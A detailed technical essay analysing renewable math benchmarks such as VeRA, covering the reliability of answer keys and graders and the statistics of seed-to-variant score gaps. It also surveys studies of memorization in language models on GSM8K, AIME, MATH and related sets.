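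The paper abbreviates this question, so the full wording may have settled which angle it meant. The revised version specifies the angle convention, which removes the ambiguity. Noise discrimination would not have found the ambiguity, because none of its trials would include 375. A judge that treats 60° as the angle inside the triangle accepts 600 and rejects 597, 604 and 608, so all five of its verdicts are as expected.

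In the main run on Beyond-AIME, the judge rejected 44.0% of the hardened candidates that had passed the earlier checks. Cheng and colleagues looked at 50 of its rejections and concluded that some were mistakes, especially on very hard problems. The surviving questions are therefore more likely to be ones whose answers GPT-5 can confirm.

They also ran a debate study, in which models argue about an answer and a judge decides whether to accept it. The judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was 55.1% in one condition and 92.5% in the other. In the first condition, about 45 of every 100 accepted answers were wrong. A judge's approval is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct until someone has measured that judge's precision in the same conditions.

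### What the experts found

In the audit of equivalent variants, experts accepted all 220 items. Cheng and colleagues tested models on the same number of variants (60 from AIME 2024, 60 from AIME 2025 and 100 from Beyond-AIME). Eleven of the Beyond-AIME items were fallbacks rather than new questions. Excluding those, the experts found no errors in 209 variants.

No errors in a sample does not mean that the error rate is zero. If a fraction e of all variants were wrong, the chance of finding none in n independent variants would be

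(1 − e)ⁿ

The usual upper limit is the value of e that makes this chance 5%. For 209 variants, this limit is 1.4%. The shortcut 3/n gives almost the same number.

Variants from one family share an answer program, so they are not independent, and a wrong formula may make several of them wrong together. Counting each family once is safer. With 30 families from each AIME year and 89 from Beyond-AIME, there were 149 in all, and zero errors in 149 gives an upper limit of 2.0% on the error rate.

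That limit applies to new questions from families like these. Among the 209 variants, the only wrong answer keys left are ones the experts overlooked. If the models were tested on these variants, as the matching totals suggest, wrong keys can explain very little of any drop in scores on them. The audit is weaker evidence about the GSM8K families, which it seems not to have covered, and no evidence about hardened questions.

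Hardened questions did much worse. An audit of 2,299 candidates found 75.4% acceptable at first and 95.1% acceptable after repairs, which left about 113 still unacceptable.

The figure of 2,299 is also the number of hardened questions in the first version's result tables, if the ones selected as hardest are counted separately. The audit therefore probably covered questions that had already passed the answer judge. In that case, about a quarter of the questions that passed still needed repair or removal, far more than the one error in 50 found in the calibration. Some of them may have had correct answers but poor wording. Even so, these numbers are a good reason not to rely on the first version's advertised "human-free verification" for hardened questions.

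Other projects that generate new tasks have similar problems. For *X-Coder* (2026), reviewers checked 150 synthetic programming tasks and found that 12.7% of the reference solutions were wrong, although the tasks had been through two kinds of automatic verification. Most of the wrong test answers were empty expected outputs, which a filter could remove. VeRA's equivalent variants have an advantage over these tasks because each family starts from a question with a known answer.

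### When the seed itself is wrong

Anchoring assumes that the seed's official answer is correct, which is not always true for GSM8K. *KisMATH* (2025) took 1,000 random questions from the GSM8K test set and examined those where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the official answer. Eleven had wrong official answers and nine were ambiguous, about 2% of the sample. This search would have missed any wrong official answer that o3 also gave.

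Faults like these matter most when models are close to a perfect score. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cleaned up several benchmarks by hand and found that on most of them, the majority of the models' apparent errors came from wrong labels or bad questions. The difference between a model that scores 97% and one that scores 98% may mostly reflect how they respond to faulty questions.

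Cheng and colleagues used two strong models as a rough probe for such faults in GSM8K. They counted the questions that both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong, then did the same for one new variant of each:

| | Original questions | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 wrong | 44 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro wrong | 38 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 28 (2.12%) | 10 (0.76%) |

If the two models made mistakes independently, their errors would overlap on only about one of the original questions and usually on none of the variants. An overlap of 28 suggests a common cause, and the KisMATH check makes faulty questions a plausible one. Cheng and colleagues interpret the fall to 10 as a sign that rewriting removed ambiguity and noise.

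That is probably part of the explanation, but easier numbers or simpler wording would have the same effect. All 1,319 specifications passed anchoring, so each answer program reproduced the official answer, even where that answer was wrong. At the rate found in KisMATH, about 15 of the official answers are wrong. In those cases, the teacher may have improved the question by rewording it so that the official answer became correct. Or it may have written a program that repeats the original mistake, so that many variants of that seed have wrong answers too. The 10 variants that both models missed would be the obvious place to look for these errors, since a shared miss could mean either a wrong answer key or a hard question.

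### Questions that no program can answer

Cheng and colleagues also extended their method to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Code can't compute the answers to many of these, so a language model checks them. A script paraphrases a question, changes one of the wrong options or makes a controlled substitution. The model then answers the new version several times, and the script keeps that version if most replies match the expected answer. About 85% of the paraphrases and about 70% of the versions with changed options passed. In total, the script kept 871 variants.

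"Verified" means much less for these than it does for the triangle. The check shows that a model usually gives the expected answer, which can happen for the wrong reason. If the model has memorized the original question, it may pick the original answer even when the rewrite has made that answer wrong.

The filter can also remove hard questions, even if every rewrite is perfect. Suppose the model answers each version five times, and the script keeps a version if at least three of the answers are correct. A question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time has a 99% chance of passing, while one that it answers correctly 20% of the time has only a 6% chance. If the full set contains equal numbers of both kinds, an equally capable model would score 55% on it and about 86% on the filtered set.

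The average model score on GPQA-Diamond was almost the same for seeds and variants, which Cheng and colleagues treat as evidence that rewriting does no harm by itself. It may well be harmless there, but a filter that favours easy questions could hide a real drop in scores. The filter can't have removed most of the benchmark, because the 871 variants average 4.4 per seed, but its bias could still matter if the losses were concentrated among the hardest seeds. Reporting how many variants survived for each seed would help to settle this.

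### Marking the model's reply

A test can give a wrong score even when its answer key is correct. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates grading problems from ambiguous questions and incorrect keys. VeRA's answer program computes the correct answer, 420. A separate program, the grader, has to extract the answer from a model's reply and check whether it is equivalent to 420. None of the six layers tests the grader.

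Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited 307,420 verdicts from four widely used graders. She rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, so any rejection of the new form was a grader error and nobody needed to judge the case by hand. She also altered answers to make them wrong and checked whether the graders accepted them.

The graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten correct answers they were supposed to handle. Two settings of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default setting's failures. Both settings accepted one half written as a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop.

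One grader instead accepted wrong answers when the numbers were large. It allowed a relative difference of 0.01%, which is exactly 1 at 10,000, so it rejected every answer that was off by one below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upward. This fault would not affect the original AIME questions, whose answers never exceed 999, but new numbers can produce larger answers. For example, the triangle with radii 89 and 22 has the answer 11,748, and this grader would also accept 11,749.

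Rounding can also make the checker reject a correct answer. Another of VeRA's hardened triangles has the printed answer 2755.94, while the full value is about 2755.94104. Cheng and colleagues allow numerical answers to differ by 0.001. If that is an absolute difference and the key stores the full value, the checker would reject a reply of 2755.94, which is off by about 0.00104.

Xin does not estimate how much these faults change a model's benchmark score. The 53.8% is not the share of real replies that a grader gets right, because models use some of her test forms more often than others. A fault that affects seeds and variants equally has little effect on a comparison between them. But faults can distort the comparison when the variants have larger numbers, or decimals where the seeds had whole numbers, because the grader may then mark one set more strictly than the other.

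More open-ended work is harder to grade, and whether a grader tends to reject correct work or accept wrong work depends partly on who wrote it. On a benchmark of computer tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that model-written checking programs mostly failed by rejecting correct work. Even the programs from their own system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The official programs more often accepted wrong work. A number is much easier to check than a finished computer task, so graders for mathematics benchmarks should make fewer errors, provided someone has tested them on the kinds of answers the new questions produce.

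## How to measure the gap between original and variant scores

The seed-to-variant gap is a model's accuracy on the variants minus its accuracy on their seeds, in percentage points, so a negative gap means the model did worse on the variants. The 16 models that Cheng and colleagues tested averaged 84.46% on the AIME 2024 seeds and 70.25% on the variants, a mean gap of −14.21 points. Even when the answer keys are correct and both sets are graded the same way, chance can produce a gap. Some gap statistics would also look alarming for a model with no weakness.

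### What the statistics measure

Take N families. Let a be a model's accuracy on one family's seed and b its average accuracy on that family's variants. Then

mean gap = 100 × (sum of b − a over all families) / N

Averaging within each family before averaging across families keeps a family with many variants from counting more than the others. This matters for the set made from GPQA-Diamond, whose seeds don't all have the same number of variants.

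Cheng and colleagues also suggest reporting conditional stability, the chance that a model solves a variant given that it solved the seed:

conditional stability = P(solves both) / P(solves the seed)

Conditional stability, the share of solved seeds whose variants the model also solves, is easy to misread. Suppose a model has no familiarity with any question, the variants are exactly as hard as the seeds, and the model solves each question with probability 0.9, with independent errors. Its conditional stability is 0.81/0.9 = 0.9, so it fails the variant for one in ten of the seeds it solves. In 60 pairs, it would solve the seed and fail the variant about five times, and do the opposite about five times. The mean gap depends only on the difference between those two counts, which here is zero on average. Examples of the first kind, such as the grid problem from the AIME, show that such failures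 happen, but a tester has to count the opposite cases too.

The baseline also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If p is the model's chance of solving a question from a given family and p̄ is the average of p over all families, then without familiarity

conditional stability = p̄ + Var(p)/p̄

A model that always solves 90% of the families and never solves the rest scores 90%, but its conditional stability is 1. Testers can measure the baseline from the five attempts behind Avg@5 by checking how often a model that solved a seed on one attempt solves it on another. A stability of 0.9 is worrying if the model repeats its success on the same seed 99% of the time, but not if it does so 90% of the time.

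A stricter statistic is the share of families in which the model solves all k variants. If errors are independent and the model solves each variant with the same probability p, that share is pᵏ. For example, a model that is right 97% of the time with independent errors solves all four variants in about 88.5% of families (0.97⁴). If its errors all fall in the same 3% of families, it solves all four variants in 97% of families. The share shows whether errors cluster only when compared with pᵏ. It also tends to fall as k grows, so results with four variants per family are not comparable with results with ten.

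The remaining two statistics compare models with each other. The spread is the standard deviation of the models' scores, and a larger spread usually means that a benchmark separates the models better. But noise also widens the spread, so a test that gave every model a random score would have a large spread without measuring any real difference between them.

Rank correlation measures whether seeds and variants put the models in the same order. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are n models, Spearman's version is

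ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

when no models tie. It is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. In their first version, Cheng and colleagues report 0.927 for GPQA-Diamond and 0.712 for GSM8K. They argue that a low value on a saturated benchmark is often the intended signal, because it means that the fixed questions were hiding real differences. It can also mean that there was no reliable order to preserve. All 16 models scored between 93.9% and 95.6% on the GSM8K seeds, so small changes are enough to reshuffle them.

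*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, by Dong, Zhan and Hu, shows how fragile such a ranking can be on SWE-bench Verified. The top ten agents were within 3.6 points of each other, and a paired test over the tasks could not distinguish any two of them. Correcting the benchmark's faulty verdicts reversed eight of 18 neighbouring pairs in the top 30, but removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. For a renewable benchmark, the natural comparison is the rank correlation between two fresh draws of variants. If that is also about 0.7, the reshuffling is not specific to the seeds.

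### How much recall adds to a score

A simple model shows what size of gap to expect from familiarity. Suppose a model answers a share f of the seeds from recall and always gets those right. It works out the rest, and every variant, with accuracy c. Then

seed score = f + (1 − f)c

variant score = c

seed score − variant score = f(1 − c)

Recall only helps on questions that the model would otherwise have failed, which is where the factor 1 − c comes from. Here is the excess in points for three values of f:

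| Fresh accuracy c | f = 25% | f = 50% | f = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 70% | 7.5 | 15 | 30 |
| 95% | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |

A model that scores 95% on fresh variants gains only 2.5 points from recalling half the original benchmark. On GSM8K, where variant scores average about 95%, a model could therefore recall much of the benchmark and still show only a small gap.

AIME 2024 leaves more room for recall to raise the score, since c is 70.25%. An excess of 14.21 points gives f = 14.21/29.75, or about 48%. Under this model's assumptions, recall would supply the answers to about 14 of the 30 problems.

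That figure depends on several assumptions, and the most important is that seeds and variants are equally hard. Let c₀ be the accuracy on the seeds without recall and c₁ the accuracy on the variants. The excess is then

f(1 − c₀) + (c₀ − c₁)

where the second term is difficulty drift. If the variants are five points harder than their seeds, f falls from 48% to about 37%. If they are 14.21 points harder, f is zero. One gap gives one equation with two unknowns, so no amount of precision in measuring it can separate recall from drift.

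The estimate also depends on which seeds the model recalls. If they are the harder ones, with a fresh accuracy of 50%, recalling 28% of the seeds is enough to add 14.21 points. If they are easy ones that it would solve 90% of the time without recall, recalling all 30 would add only 10 points, and something else must explain the rest of the gap. Famous problems with many published solutions may well include both kinds, so "about 48%" is best read as the gap converted into other units, not as a measure of how much a model remembers.

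### More variants cannot replace more problems

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. A score then depends on luck both in the choice of questions and in the model's answers. With n questions and K answers to each,

variance of the score = (question variance + answer variance/K) / n

Extra answers per question reduce only the second part of the variance. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, going from one answer to two cuts the total variance by a third. Five answers cut it by 53%, and no number of answers can cut it by more than 67%.

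A renewable benchmark has another level, because several variants come from the same family. For N families with k variants each, the variance of the mean gap is roughly

τ²/N + σ²/(Nk)

Here τ is how much the true gap differs between families, and σ is how much results vary within a family. Drawing more variants shrinks the second term and leaves the first alone. To put numbers on this, assume that both τ and σ are 30 points:

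| Families | Variants per family | Total variants | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 5.7 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 5.5 |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 3.9 |

On these assumptions, 120 variants from 120 families give a more precise answer than 30,000 variants from 30.

Drawing more variants does not reduce the random variation in the model's answers to the seeds, just as it does not reduce τ. Testers can reduce this variation only by running the model on the seeds more times.

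In their first version, Cheng and colleagues recommend drawing at least five independent sets of variants from the same families and reporting how much the score varies between sets. This estimates the second term well, but it leaves out τ²/N because the families are the same in every set. The score can therefore look far more certain than it is.

The standard remedy is a clustered standard error, which counts related questions as a group. Its square is

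(1/n²) × sum over families of (sum of the family's deviations from the overall mean)²

The standard error grows when variants in a family tend to succeed or fail together, because their deviations add up before being squared. If the variants' results are unrelated, positive and negative deviations mostly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. When all families are the same size, taking the ordinary standard error of the family averages gives almost the same answer.

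The correction can be large. Miller calculated it for MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school problems, each translated into several languages to make 2,500 questions. The ordinary standard error was 0.86 points and the clustered standard error was 1.62, so the 2,500 questions were about as informative as 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary error. Variants of one seed are similar to each other, as MGSM's translations of one problem are, although new numbers may make the variants somewhat less alike.

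The standard error also depends on how consistent a model's repeated answers are. A model that scored 84.46% on AIME 2024 gave 150 answers, five to each of 30 questions. Treating them as answers to 150 separate questions gives a standard error of 3.0 points. If the five answers to each question were either all right or all wrong, the standard error would be 6.6 points. Most models will fall between the two.

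Miller also recommends paired differences when two models answer the same questions. An easy question raises both scores, so subtracting question by question removes that shared effect. The same applies to seeds and their variants, which is why the mean gap above uses differences within each family. These methods are decades old, and *evalci* (2026) provides them in a Python library for tables of evaluation results.

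### Intervals over models and intervals over problems

Cheng and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals from the gaps of the 16 models, dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by the square root of 16 to get the standard error. Applying this method to the per-model scores gives a 95% interval of 11.4 to 17.0 points for the drop on AIME 2024.

An interval over problems instead treats the 30 families as the sample. If the average gap varies between families with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 30/√30, or about 5.5 points, even with unlimited variants. The interval then runs from about 3.5 to 25 points, which is still clear evidence of a drop but leaves its size uncertain.

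The choice between calculating the interval over models or over problems matters more when comparing two years. The mean drop was 7.1 points larger on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025. Over models, the interval for that difference is 4.3 to 10.0 points, which fits the description "statistically significant" in the conference abstract by Cheng and colleagues. Over problems, the combined standard error for the two years is about 7.7 points (5.5 × √2), so the interval runs from about −8 to 22 points and includes zero.

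The 30-point spread is an assumption. It is plausible because a single family's gap can be anywhere from −100 to 100, but the true spread could be much smaller. If it were below about 14 points, the difference between the years would pass the usual test over problems. Cheng and colleagues have released their questions and code, so anyone with the models' answers could calculate each family's average gap and replace the assumption with an estimate.

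An interval over models reflects uncertainty about whether similar models would show the same pattern on these questions, while an interval over problems reflects uncertainty about whether these models would show it on other problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the test includes all of them, so a claim that these models do worse on variants of those 30 can reasonably ignore uncertainty from the choice of problems. But a claim that older problems cause larger drops because of their age goes beyond these two sets of 30, so it has to account for that uncertainty.

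The 16 models are also not independent, because they come from only nine developers, with three models each from OpenAI and ByteDance, and models from one developer probably share much of their training data. Treating each developer as a cluster would give fewer independent units and might widen even the interval over models.

With a spread of 30 points, a tester would need about 280 problems per year to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 7.1 points, but the AIME produces only 30. Pooling several older years and several newer ones would help more than generating more variants of the 2024 and 2025 problems.

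### How one model changed the GSM8K result

In the first version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues report that the spread between models on GSM8K rose from 0.6 points on the seeds to 2.3 on the variants. They take this as evidence that fresh variants can separate models that looked equal on a saturated benchmark. The conference abstract still includes the claim "4× dispersion on GSM8K".

Nearly all of that increase in spread comes from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 95.0% on the seeds and 86.6% on the variants, while the other 15 models all scored slightly higher on the variants. Without it, the spread is about 0.8 points on the variants and 0.6 on the seeds. One model can have this much effect because a standard deviation squares each model's distance from the mean, and Kimi K2 Thinking accounts for 84% of the total of those squares on the variants.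 It affects the rank correlation less, since a model can't fall below last place. Leaving it out raises that correlation only from 0.74 to 0.80, calculated from the rounded scores.

Kimi K2 Thinking's other scores suggest a fault in some of the test runs rather than a brittle model. The table compares its scores with the average of the other 15 models. The "hardest" questions are the hardened variants that a language model picked as most difficult for each seed.

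| Questions | Kimi K2 Thinking | Other 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 1983–2001, original | 59.6% | 91.8% |
| AIME 1983–2001, hardened | 71.4% | 73.8% |
| AIME 2024 II, original | 85.7% | 84.9% |
| AIME 2024 II, hardened | 15.1% | 71.3% |
| AIME 2024 II, hardest of the hardened | 45.7% | 59.4% |
| Beyond-AIME, original | 54.8% | 58.6% |
| Beyond-AIME, variants | 44.0% | 58.2% |

The model did better on the hardened versions of the old AIME problems than on the originals. On AIME 2024 II, it scored three times as high on the 14 hardest questions as on the full set of 70 they came from. If both scores came from the same answers, it solved 45.7% of the hardest questions and only 7.5% of the easier ones. Lack of skill doesn't produce that pattern, but failed requests or replies that hit a length limit could, and they could also explain the drop on GSM8K.

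The revised paper includes a reanalysis without Kimi K2 Thinking. Removing the model barely changes the AIME comparison, where the mean drops become 14.4 points for 2024 and 7.1 for 2025. It matters more when the overall gap is small, as on Beyond-AIME, where the mean drop shrinks from 1.0 to 0.4 points. Removing a model because its scores look odd is a choice made after seeing the results, so the best test would be to run the model again and inspect its replies.

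Gemini 3 Pro may have the same problem as Kimi K2 Thinking. It scored 94.0% on the 30 AIME 2024 seeds, with nine wrong answers out of 150. A separate table lists its score on 14 of those problems as 75.7%, with 17 wrong answers out of 70. The two scores can't come from the same run, because the second includes more errors than the first. Even if all nine errors in the first run were on those 14 problems, it would have scored 87.1% on them, more than 11 points higher than the other run. Some of that difference may be chance, but a difference this large on identical questions is a reason to measure the seeds and the variants at the same time and with the same settings.

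### Regression to the mean, and a lesson from ImageNet

A similar problem arose years earlier in image recognition. For about a decade, developers had tuned their programs against the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. The program that did best on the original images scored 82.9% on those and 72.2% on the new ones.

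"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" splits the difference between the old and new scores into three parts: the effect of tuning to the old test images, a real difference between the two collections, and chance in drawing the new images. With 10,000 new images, chance could explain only about one percentage point. The researchers also judged tuning an unlikely cause, because the models kept almost the same order and the better ones lost slightly less. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, later models should have lost more.

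That argument only partly applies to language models. In the recall model above, the drop is f(1 − c), so better language models lose less even if every one recalls the same share of the questions.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They had tried to prevent this by matching the two sets on selection frequency, the share of paid annotators who agreed that an image's label was correct. About ten annotators looked at each image, so the measured frequency was only an estimate.

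Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to that estimate. They explain the error with two piles of coins, one in which every coin always lands heads and one in which every coin is fair. If each coin is flipped ten times, about one in a thousand of the fair coins will land heads every time, matching the record of the rigged coins. If those fair coins are flipped again, only about half will land heads.

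This is regression to the mean. Items chosen for an extreme result were usually lucky as well as good, so they tend to do worse when measured again. The candidate photographs for the new test were of lower average quality than ImageNet's, so those with a high measured frequency were more likely to have been lucky. Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new annotators. The average frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the original measurements had put the new ones slightly ahead. After they corrected for the bias, the average accuracy drop shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. The advantage of the better programs became too small to distinguish from zero.

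A tester can make the same mistake by matching variants to seeds on a noisy measure of difficulty, such as how often a few models solve them. The mistake is even easier to make when selecting seeds by their results. Suppose a model solves every question with probability 0.9, and the tester keeps only the seeds it solved five times out of five. About 59% of the seeds qualify. The model's score on them is 100% by construction, while its score on their variants is still 90%, so the score drops ten points even though the variants are no harder.

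A milder version of this problem arises when picking the most brittle model from a table. On AIME 2024, random variation in a model's answers can alone give its gap a standard error of up to about 4 points. If 16 models had that standard error and the same true gap, the one with the largest measured drop would typically look about 7 points worse than average. Testing that model on a new set of variants, and again on the seeds, would show how much of its apparent weakness was luck.

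Engstrom and colleagues also split the original annotations, using five annotators' votes to choose images and the rest to measure them. They found that the votes used for choosing overstated the selection frequency by two to three points. Testers can split repeated answers in the same way. With five answers to each seed, they can use two to select the seeds and the other three to score them. For the model that is right 90% of the time, the seed score would then be about 90% instead of 100%, and the false drop would disappear.

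## What tests with fresh variants have found

Researchers who tested models on fresh questions have reported score drops ranging from zero to about 80%. Differences in scoring rules account for a good part of that range, and the studies also used different models and questions. To create the fresh questions, most teams drew new values for the same computation, one wrote entirely new questions, and another edited problems so that the original method no longer worked.

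### Grade-school and high-school problems

In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) reported the largest early drop in accuracy. They rewrote part of MATH by hand as small programs, which they used to release periodic snapshots of new questions requiring the same computation as the originals. Accuracy on this version, Functional MATH, was 58.35% to 80.31% lower than on the original problems.

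Those percentages are relative, so a fall from 50% to 20% counts as 60% although it is 30 points. A model also got credit for a problem only if it solved it in every snapshot, which lowers scores even if new values make the questions no harder. For example, a model that solves any question, old or new, with probability 0.5 would score 50% on the originals. With three snapshots and independent errors, it would score 12.5% on the functional version, a relative drop of 75%. Real models fail some families of problems much more often than others, so the rule would lower their scores by less than that, but it still makes the published range a poor estimate of the effect of new numbers alone.

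In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems that human annotators wrote without templates. They matched the set to GSM8K on features such as the number of steps, the size of the answer and how often people solve the problems. None of the new problems was based on a particular GSM8K question, so the two sets required similar computations only on average. Models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Several model families, including Phi and Mistral, scored lower on GSM1k at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

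The GSM1k team also measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K questions. Models that assigned higher probability tended to have larger drops in accuracy on the new questions (Spearman's r² was 0.36). Prior exposure to GSM8K would produce this pattern, but most of the variation between models remains unexplained. The leading models' small drops are weak evidence that they had not seen GSM8K, because a model that can solve nearly every new question gains very little from remembering old ones.

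GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, kept the calculations in 100 GSM8K questions and generated 50 new versions of the set. Scores for the 25 models tested varied a lot between versions. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat this spread as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance could produce it. If a model has a 0.8 probability of solving each question, its score on a 100-question test has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such tests will typically be about 18 points apart.

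Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the 100 original questions than they did on average across the new versions. GPT-4o scored about 95% on both, so the gap was mostly among smaller models. Changing only the names also lowered scores less than changing only the numbers. However, all 25 comparisons used the same 100 originals. If those questions happened to have easier numbers than the ones the templates produced, nearly every model would do better on them, whether or not it had seen them before.

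### From MATH's hardest level to the Putnam

Grade-school problems are too easy to reveal large drops in strong models' scores, so later studies used harder ones. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues took 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, and annotators wrote two new versions of each: a simple edit that the original method can still solve, and a hard edit that changes the wording only a little but makes that method fail. On the hard edits, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 16.49 points lower than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 12.9 points lower. The drops on the simple edits were much smaller.

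Only the simple edits count as variants here, because they need the same computation as the originals. The drop on the hard edits combines at least two possible effects. The new problems may be more difficult, and the model may be applying the old method where it doesn't work. The annotators wrote each version individually, so nobody can generate another set automatically once these 558 questions have circulated as widely as the originals.

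*Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), by Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, tests models on problems from the William Lowell Putnam Competition, a difficult contest for university students in North America. The benchmark has 522 original problems, and programs generate variants of 100 of them by changing variables and constants while keeping the computation the same. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest of the 19 models, scored 41.9% on the originals and 19.6 points lower on the variants, a drop of almost half. The other 18 models also did worse on the variants, ten of them by enough that the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores did not overlap.

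Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) reported even larger losses in *VAR-MATH*, which turned problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the easier AMC 2023 contest into templates. They mostly tested models trained by reinforcement learning, many of them small. The average relative declines were about 48% on the AMC, 59% on AIME 2024 and 73% on AIME 2025. The variants again kept the computation the same, but a model had to solve several versions of a problem to get credit.

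Under this rule, lower scores produce larger relative declines. If a model solves each question with probability 0.4 and must solve two versions, its score falls from 40% to 16%, a decline of 60%. At a probability of 0.2, it falls from 20% to 4%, a decline of 80%. A harder contest can therefore show a larger decline even when new values don't affect the model's accuracy. This affects comparisons between the two AIME years. VAR-MATH has the larger decline on the newer contest and VeRA has the larger drop on the older one, but these results don't conflict because they come from different models and ways of counting.

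### Thirty-three models on RV-Bench

The benchmark by Hong and colleagues avoids much of this difficulty, because it reports ordinary accuracy on seeds and variants alongside the stricter scores. It keeps each question's computation and changes the values. The models date mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and the table gives the MATH and LeetCode halves separately:

| Model | MATH seeds | MATH variants | LeetCode seeds | LeetCode variants |
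|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97.4% | 92.5% | 82.6% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 92.5% | 80.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 76.7% | 61.7% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 87.8% | 72.7% | 54.8% | 37.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 39.1% | 24.5% | 34.8% | 21.6% |
| Average of all 33 models | 75.9% | 66.1% | 55.1% | 45.3% |

All 33 models did worse on the variants in both halves. On MATH, the ten models with the best overall scores lost 7.0 points on average, and the ten with the worst lost 12.8. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, lost the most on MATH, 15.1 points. It beat GPT-4o by four points on the MATH seeds but trailed it by four on the variants.

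The average drop was almost the same in both halves, at 9.9 points on MATH and 9.8 on LeetCode. Hong and colleagues chose LeetCode because its programming problems, rewritten as mathematics questions, were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. The similar drops are somewhat surprising, because scores should have fallen less on the LeetCode half if familiarity with the exact seed questions were the main cause. But the LeetCode half is not a clean control, because the original programming problems are public and models may have learned their examples.

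DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated in a few problem families, which its average drop does not show. The model solved all 115 MATH seeds and missed 43 of the 575 variants. Hong and colleagues report that in seven families, each made up of a seed and its five variants, it solved the seed but at most one variant. Those families therefore account for at least 28 of the 43 errors. The model solved all five variants in 85% of families, compared with the 68% expected if errors were independent and equally likely on every variant.

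When a model solves the seed but then fails four or five variants in a row, its method may work only for the seed's values, the variants' values may be harder, or the answer program may be wrong. Hong and colleagues also required the model's answer to match the key's text exactly, so a correct answer of 8/√89 would be marked wrong if the key were 0.85. Each of the 14 highest-ranked models showed this pattern of failures in between five and ten MATH families. If these were largely the same families for every model, a fault in the questions or the marking would be more likely than 14 separate weaknesses. A list of the families each model failed would show whether they overlap.

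### VeRA's results on four benchmarks

Cheng and colleagues tested a newer and stronger group of models, all available by late 2025. It included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, along with models from ByteDance, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax. The prompts contained no solved examples. The scores are Avg@5, averaged over all 16 models:

| Source | Seeds | Variants | Score on seeds | Score on variants | Gap (points) | Models that fell |
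|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 2,638 | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 100 | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 60 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 60 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 | 16 of 16 |

Only the two AIME years showed a clear drop. The models scored about five points higher on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025 with the original problems, but about two points lower with the variants. The original scores therefore give the wrong order of difficulty for this set of variants, although two points is a small margin with only 30 families in each year.

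The drop was also larger on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025 for 14 of the 16 individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost ten points on each, and only GPT-5.1-chat-latest lost more on AIME 2025.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the AIME comparison with variants written by other teachers. With Gemini 3 Pro as the teacher, the average drops were 12.8 points for 2024 and 6.9 for 2025. With Claude Opus 4.6, they were 15.1 and 6.3. So the result does not depend on how GPT-5 in particular chooses numbers or wording. All three sets came from the same 60 contest problems, though, so their agreement does not show whether scores would drop similarly on other years of the AIME.

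Beyond-AIME is at least as hard as the AIME but much less widely used, and the average score on it barely changed. Even if the whole change came from the 89 variants that don't restate their seeds, the average on those variants would have changed by only about 1.2 points. Some models' scores changed more. Qwen3-Max gained 5.2 points, while DeepSeek V3.1 lost 5.8 and Kimi K2 Thinking lost 10.8.

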